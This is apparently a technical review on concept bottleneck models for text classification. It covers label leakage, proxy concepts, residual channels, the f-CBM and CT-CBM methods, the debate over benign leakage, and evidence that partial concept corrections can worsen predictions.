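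But the same numbers can come from a bad vocabulary. Suppose the concepts are "satisfied customer", "enthusiastic tone", "good experience", "would return" and "would recommend", and a poor scorer scores each one wrong at random for 20% of reviews. The majority is again right 94% of the time, because the vote cancels out scoring errors. A user would see five separate reasons, although all five concepts measure effectively the same thing.

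The scores and labels have the same statistical pattern in both cases, so no test based on them alone can distinguish the two vocabularies. More careful annotation by people can reveal the difference, because "satisfied customer" will then match the label almost every time. "Good food" will still match it only about 80% of the time, since some customers have a good meal and a bad evening. A developer could therefore have people annotate a sample of texts before applying the limit, instead of relying on the scorer's answers.

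### What filtering costs

The clearest measurements of how much filtering hurts come from work on images. Oikarinen and colleagues retrained their models without the class-name filter but kept the other filters.

| Dataset | With the class-name filter | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.26% (142 concepts) | 86.74% (148 concepts) |
| ImageNet | 71.89% (4,380 concepts) | 71.93% (4,671 concepts) |

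The filter, which removes concepts such as "cars" from the explanation of "automobile", lowered accuracy by about half a point on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNet. However, a model with hundreds of soft scores can often recover the label even from unrelated concepts, so the stable accuracy doesn't prove that the remaining concepts explain the predictions.

Filtering can reduce accuracy more when a vocabulary is small or the classes are hard to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, Shi and colleagues' filters for length, class names and redundancy together reduced the average number of concepts per class from 26.4 to 17.5. They don't report accuracy with and without the filters, but they did retrain models on random subsets of their vocabularies. Keeping 3,000 of 4,751 concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet only from 81.7% to 81.5%, while keeping 200 of 370 on the bird photographs lowered it from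 76.5% to 65.5%.

For text, comparing LFD with TBM gives only a rough indication of how much performance is lost by avoiding proxies. On the four AG News tasks, where TBM had concepts with correlations above 0.60, LFD averaged 82.5% and TBM 86.0%. On the other six tasks, LFD averaged 63.1% and TBM 60.5%. But LFD also used a different language model to propose concepts, usually had more of them, and combined them with boosted decision trees instead of a linear layer. These advantages may hide part of the loss.

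The 13-point gap on sarcasm is the largest in TBM's favour. Raters judged that most of TBM's concepts on that task practically gave away the answer, so its accuracy probably came largely from a language model judging sarcasm directly. Wang and colleagues accept that a small set of named concepts loses information when the label depends on context and tone. LFD is also slower and more expensive. It takes 3 to 10 hours and costs $5 to $15 for 1,000 texts, compared with about $1 to $2 for TBM.

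A direct test would delete the proxies from a text bottleneck's vocabulary, retrain only the prediction layer, and compare accuracy before and after. Wang and colleagues came close when they applied their agreement test to TBM's finished vocabularies, but it rejected every concept, leaving none to retrain the layer on. No one seems to have published such a test with a filter designed to remove only proxies.

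## Should all leakage be removed?

Developers can reduce leakage while training a bottleneck, but this usually lowers accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that removing all of it is often a mistake, because a model with an incomplete set of concepts needs the extra information.

### Hard scores and residual channels

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* compares soft and hard scores on images. With joint training, a bottleneck identified the species in 70.8% of bird photographs using soft scores and 65.0% using hard ones. With independent training, hard scores did slightly better (64.4% against 63.9%). One would expect this if soft scores owed most of their advantage on the birds to extra information that joint training puts into them. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, hard scores lowered accuracy by 2.3 points with joint training and 1.6 with independent training.

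A residual channel is a set of unnamed values, computed from the input, that can carry the missing information and influence the prediction alongside the concept scores. The scores are then less likely to carry information that doesn't belong in them, but part of every prediction has no explanation.

CT-CBM, the text system of Bhan and colleagues, uses such a channel only during training. As it adds concepts, it compares the model's performance with and without the channel. It stops adding them once the model without the channel performs at least 95% as well as the model with it, and then removes the channel. For example, if the model classifies 92% of texts correctly with the channel, it must reach 87.4% without it. With BERT, CT-CBM needed only 12 concepts on AG News and reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for BERT without concepts.

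Bhan and colleagues treat this stopping rule as a test of whether the concepts are complete. But the rule depends on predicted scores, not annotated values. If joint training hides label information in the scores, an incomplete set of concepts can pass the test early. Removing the channel afterwards leaves that information in the scores.

### Penalties on information

Another remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* borrows an older principle, the information bottleneck, which keeps whatever helps to predict the label and discards the rest. Training maximises

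I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C),

where X is the input, Z is the scorer's internal representation, C is the concept scores and β sets the strength of the penalty. On the bird photographs, one version of this penalty raised the accuracy of a soft, jointly trained bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7%. The model's Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.7 to 2.0, where lower is better.

These results don't show that the penalty removes leakage of label information. The second term rewards label information in the scores, so if a "good price" score reflects the reviewer's mood, and mood predicts the label, the term favours keeping that information. The paper reports that the penalised models' scores carry more information about the label than those of ordinary bottlenecks. Since the annotated values are the same, that probably means more leakage in the sense used here, unless the ordinary scores carried less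 label information than the annotations did. The impurity score can't show whether label leakage increased, because it measures information about other concepts.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, penalise the excess label information directly. Their system, f-CBM, builds on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text, and can classify text alone. For each concept i, it adds the loss

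L_leak = [(Î(ĉ_i; y) − Î(c_i; y)) / H(y)]²,

where Î is an estimate of mutual information. This is the square of the CTL formula, except that a shortfall in label information counts as well as an excess.

To reduce this loss, training must calculate how a small change in a score would affect it, so the scores can't be sorted into bands. f-CBM instead estimates a smooth curve for the distribution of scores in each class and compares it with the curve for all texts. If the curves coincide, the score carries no information about the label. The weight on this loss starts at zero and rises during training so the scorer can learn the concepts first.

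f-CBM also replaces the linear prediction layer with a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each concept and class instead of a single weight. A concept's contribution can then level off as its score rises. This should reduce leakage, because an overly simple prediction layer is one of its causes. But the layer still adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent a concept whose effect depends on the context, like "small" for a hearing aid and a pizza.

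Moreau and colleagues illustrate the effect on N24News, a dataset of news articles with images. Early in training, scores for "athletic performance" differed clearly between food, music and technology articles, although the concept has little to do with any of them. Later in training, the three distributions were nearly the same.

### f-CBM on text alone

The table shows their results on two text-only datasets. Concept error is the root mean square error between predicted scores and annotated values. "Label-free" is an adaptation of Oikarinen and colleagues' image method. Classifiers without concepts reached 90.6% on AG News and 99.3% on DBpedia.

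| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Concept error | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Independent training | 86.6% | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| AG News | Label-free | 91.0% | 1.264 | 0.212 | 0.050 |
| AG News | CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.101 | 0.244 | 0.059 |
| AG News | f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.056 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| DBpedia | Independent training | 98.1% | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DBpedia | Label-free | 99.3% | 1.773 | 0.317 | 0.116 |
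| DBpedia | CT-CBM | 99.0% | 0.040 | 0.089 | 0.021 |
| DBpedia | f-CBM | 98.9% | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

The AG News results use the smaller of two CLIP models, and the DBpedia results use the larger. For the other two pairings of dataset and model, the published figures for independent training look like mistakes. One pairing has a CTL of 0.922, and the other repeats all four N24News figures exactly. The label-free model's concept errors are misleadingly high because its training loss does not depend on the scale of the scores.

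f-CBM comes within half a point of a classifier without concepts on both datasets, and has the lowest CTL. CT-CBM leaks heavily on AG News, which is notable because three of its developers also worked on f-CBM. On DBpedia, CT-CBM's CTL was 0.089 with the larger CLIP model but 0.448 with the smaller one, so leakage can depend a lot on the underlying model.

The low CTL is weaker evidence than it seems, because f-CBM's training loss minimises almost the same quantity. The loss treats each concept separately and squares the excess, so it hardly penalises small excesses that add up across many scores. On AG News, f-CBM is also 4 points more accurate than the independently trained model. The KAN may account for some of this gap, but on N24News replacing the linear layer with a KAN hardly changed accuracy. Measuring the conditional information in all the scores together would show whether hidden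 label information explains the rest.

The intervention results on N24News favour f-CBM, the only one of the four models whose accuracy rose consistently as the researchers replaced more concept scores with annotated values. CT-CBM's accuracy fell on N24News, whereas Bhan and colleagues had found that corrections raised it from 90.6% to 91.8% on AG News. Moreau and colleagues don't report an intervention test on text alone.

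Another of their results needs checking. They report that adding f-CBM's components to CT-CBM improved accuracy on DBpedia by 8.7%, but CT-CBM already reaches 99.3% with the same CLIP model in the main comparison.

### The argument for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's first premise is that real concept sets are usually incomplete. A set C is complete if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0,

which means that the input adds almost nothing about the label once the concept values are known. Annotation is expensive, and developers can't foresee every concept that a task will need. He adds that models with automatically generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than black boxes. That evidence comes from images. Text bottlenecks often match black boxes, but since leakage can produce the same result, this doesn't show that their vocabularies are complete.

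The second premise, that a model restricted to an incomplete set of concepts can't predict accurately, is hard to dispute. When he gave an independently trained bottleneck only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, it identified 47.6% of the species.

He also assumes, citing user studies, that people won't give up much accuracy for interpretability. This is his most doubtful premise, because a hospital might reasonably prefer a less accurate model if its doctors can check every reason for a prediction. But if we grant it, the missing information has to reach the prediction layer, and he counts every route it could take as leakage.

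Finally, he argues that leakage is benign under two conditions. For both, he assumes that the representation of each concept, Ĉ_i, consists of a part C̄_i that an intervention changes and a residual part R_i. R stands for all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i".

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

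Suppose the concept vocabulary is food, service and price, but some customers give bad reviews because the dining room was cold. Sufficiency requires the residual parts to carry the information about the cold room and anything else the three concepts miss. Localization requires that the user-correctable part of the food representation add as much information about the label as the true food value would.

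To encourage this kind of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, the label error after every concept is set to its annotated value. He proves that minimising this loss maximises sufficiency, assuming that interventions change only the concept part and that the prediction layer is flexible enough. Localization is harder to enforce directly, but he suggests it may emerge anyway, because using the corrected values is simpler for a network than storing the same information elsewhere.

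### How much does the defence establish?

His main example is a hybrid bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values. Trained with L_int, it reached 73.3% accuracy and detected concepts about as well as the independently trained model. He also compared the two models' five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were on the same concepts, compared with 4.45 for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting point. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. He concludes that the hybrid model uses its concepts much as an interpretable model does.

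But similar top weights don't show how much the other values contribute. The difference in accuracy means that the hybrid model was right and the independent one wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Since both detected concepts about equally well, the unnamed values probably determined those predictions, and a list of concepts would leave them out.

Another of his experiments weakens the case for using interventions to test faithfulness. He trained an ordinary network with L_int, treating 22 of its neurons as concept scores. The network had no bottleneck and no separate training on concepts, yet correcting those neurons improved its predictions. A model can therefore respond well to corrections even when its predictions don't depend only on its concepts.

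Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the alternative explains no more and predicts worse. This is a good argument for a residual channel if users can see how much the channel contributed to each prediction. For example, an explanation might list +2 for food, −1.5 for service, +0.5 for price and −3 for "other information". The user then knows that the three concepts don't account for the negative prediction.

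This argument is much weaker for label information hidden in an ordinary soft score. The score is a single number, so correcting it overwrites both the concept and the hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga himself says that the model can stay accurate only if interventions preserve the leaked information. Part of the disagreement is also about the word "leakage", because in the narrower sense used here, a model that keeps extra information out of its concept scores need not leak at all.

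Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to measure leakage and design it out. They consider a bottleneck interpretable only if its output can be traced uniquely to the values of its concepts. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatments from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. If the grade score also encodes signs of spread, a doctor can't see the real reason for a recommendation, and correcting the grade could change the recommended treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

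With a separate residual channel, the doctor would at least see that the grade was not the whole reason, but still wouldn't learn about the spread of the cancer. The better remedy here is to add spread as a concept and obtain the scans needed to judge it. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is more persuasive when nobody knows which concept is missing.

### Corrections that make predictions worse

A paper from October 2026 brings the two sides together. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of its authors, and so is Christopher Banerji, who worked with Parisini on the case against leakage. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, prove that the two conditions don't make interventions safe. For any error rate p below one half and any positive number n, they construct a case in which

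- the scorer gets the concept wrong with probability p,
- localization holds exactly,
- sufficiency fails only by the entropy of an event with probability p, and
- correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by at least np.

A small enough p brings the model arbitrarily close to sufficiency, but a large enough n still makes the harm arbitrarily large.

An invented example shows how correcting concept scores can reduce accuracy. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, the label depends only on whether the food was good, and 5% of the reviews are sarcastic. The scorer scores sarcastic reviews by their literal meaning, so it gets the food wrong in those reviews and no others, but a residual channel records the sarcasm. A prediction layer that reverses the food score for sarcastic reviews predicts every label correctly. Both conditions hold exactly, since the food value determines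 the label and the food score supplies the full 1 bit of information about the label once the sarcasm is known. If a user corrects every food score, the layer still reverses the scores for sarcastic reviews, so accuracy falls from 100% to 95%.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already accepted that his conditions can't guarantee useful interventions, because the result also depends on the prediction layer. The new proof shows how serious this limitation can be.

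A more practical problem is that L_int trains the model for the case where a user corrects every concept, but real users correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly reduced the average label loss, but in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction.

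They therefore add a second loss, L_mono, which penalises any increase in label loss when one more concept is corrected. With both losses, the share of orders with a harmful stage fell to 51.4%. Label accuracy stayed at about 78%, but concept error was 0.146, compared with 0.141 in models trained without either loss.

These percentages include even tiny increases in loss. With L_int alone, the largest increase averaged only 0.0054, and adding L_mono reduced it to 0.0004. In models trained without L_int or L_mono, correcting all the concepts raised the loss by 0.0198. Harm also tended to be greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained, so corrections are riskiest with the same incomplete concept sets that motivate the defence of leakage. The experiments used synthetic data and images, so the size of the problem in text is unknown.

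### Completeness and label proxies

The defence of leakage depends on concepts being incomplete, which may suggest that developers should make them complete. But the definition allows a trivial solution. If the label Y itself becomes a concept, then

I(Y; X | C, Y) = 0

for any task and any other concepts. The vocabulary is complete, and sufficiency holds because there is no missing information to preserve. The explanation is empty. This is an inference from Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, not an argument that he makes, but it shows that completeness can't be the only aim.

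An imperfect proxy has nearly the same effect. If "positive sentiment" matches a balanced label for 98% of the reviews in each class, only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the label remain. Five concepts that each match the label for 80% of reviews, with independent errors, leave 0.24 bits. A developer who chose between the two vocabularies by completeness would pick the single proxy.

The remedies for leakage don't correct this preference. CT-CBM's stopping rule would be easy to satisfy if one of the initial concepts were an accurate proxy. f-CBM's loss would even help preserve the proxy, because it penalises a score that carries less label information than its annotation. A proxy with a good scorer would also do well on label accuracy, concept accuracy and improvement under intervention, the three measures Espinosa Zarlenga uses to defend leaky models.

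His defence therefore doesn't justify presenting a proxy as a reason for the prediction. A proxy could still serve as a kind of residual channel if the explanation listed it as "overall impression" and showed its contribution separately from those of the concepts. That might be more useful than 500 unnamed values, since a user can compare an overall impression with her own.

A better aim is to make the vocabulary as complete as possible using only concepts that are not proxies, and to report how much of the label they leave unexplained. The developer can then read the reviews those concepts fail to explain and look for missing concepts. If many of the reviews mention a cold dining room, the developer can add that as a concept, which a user can check against the text.
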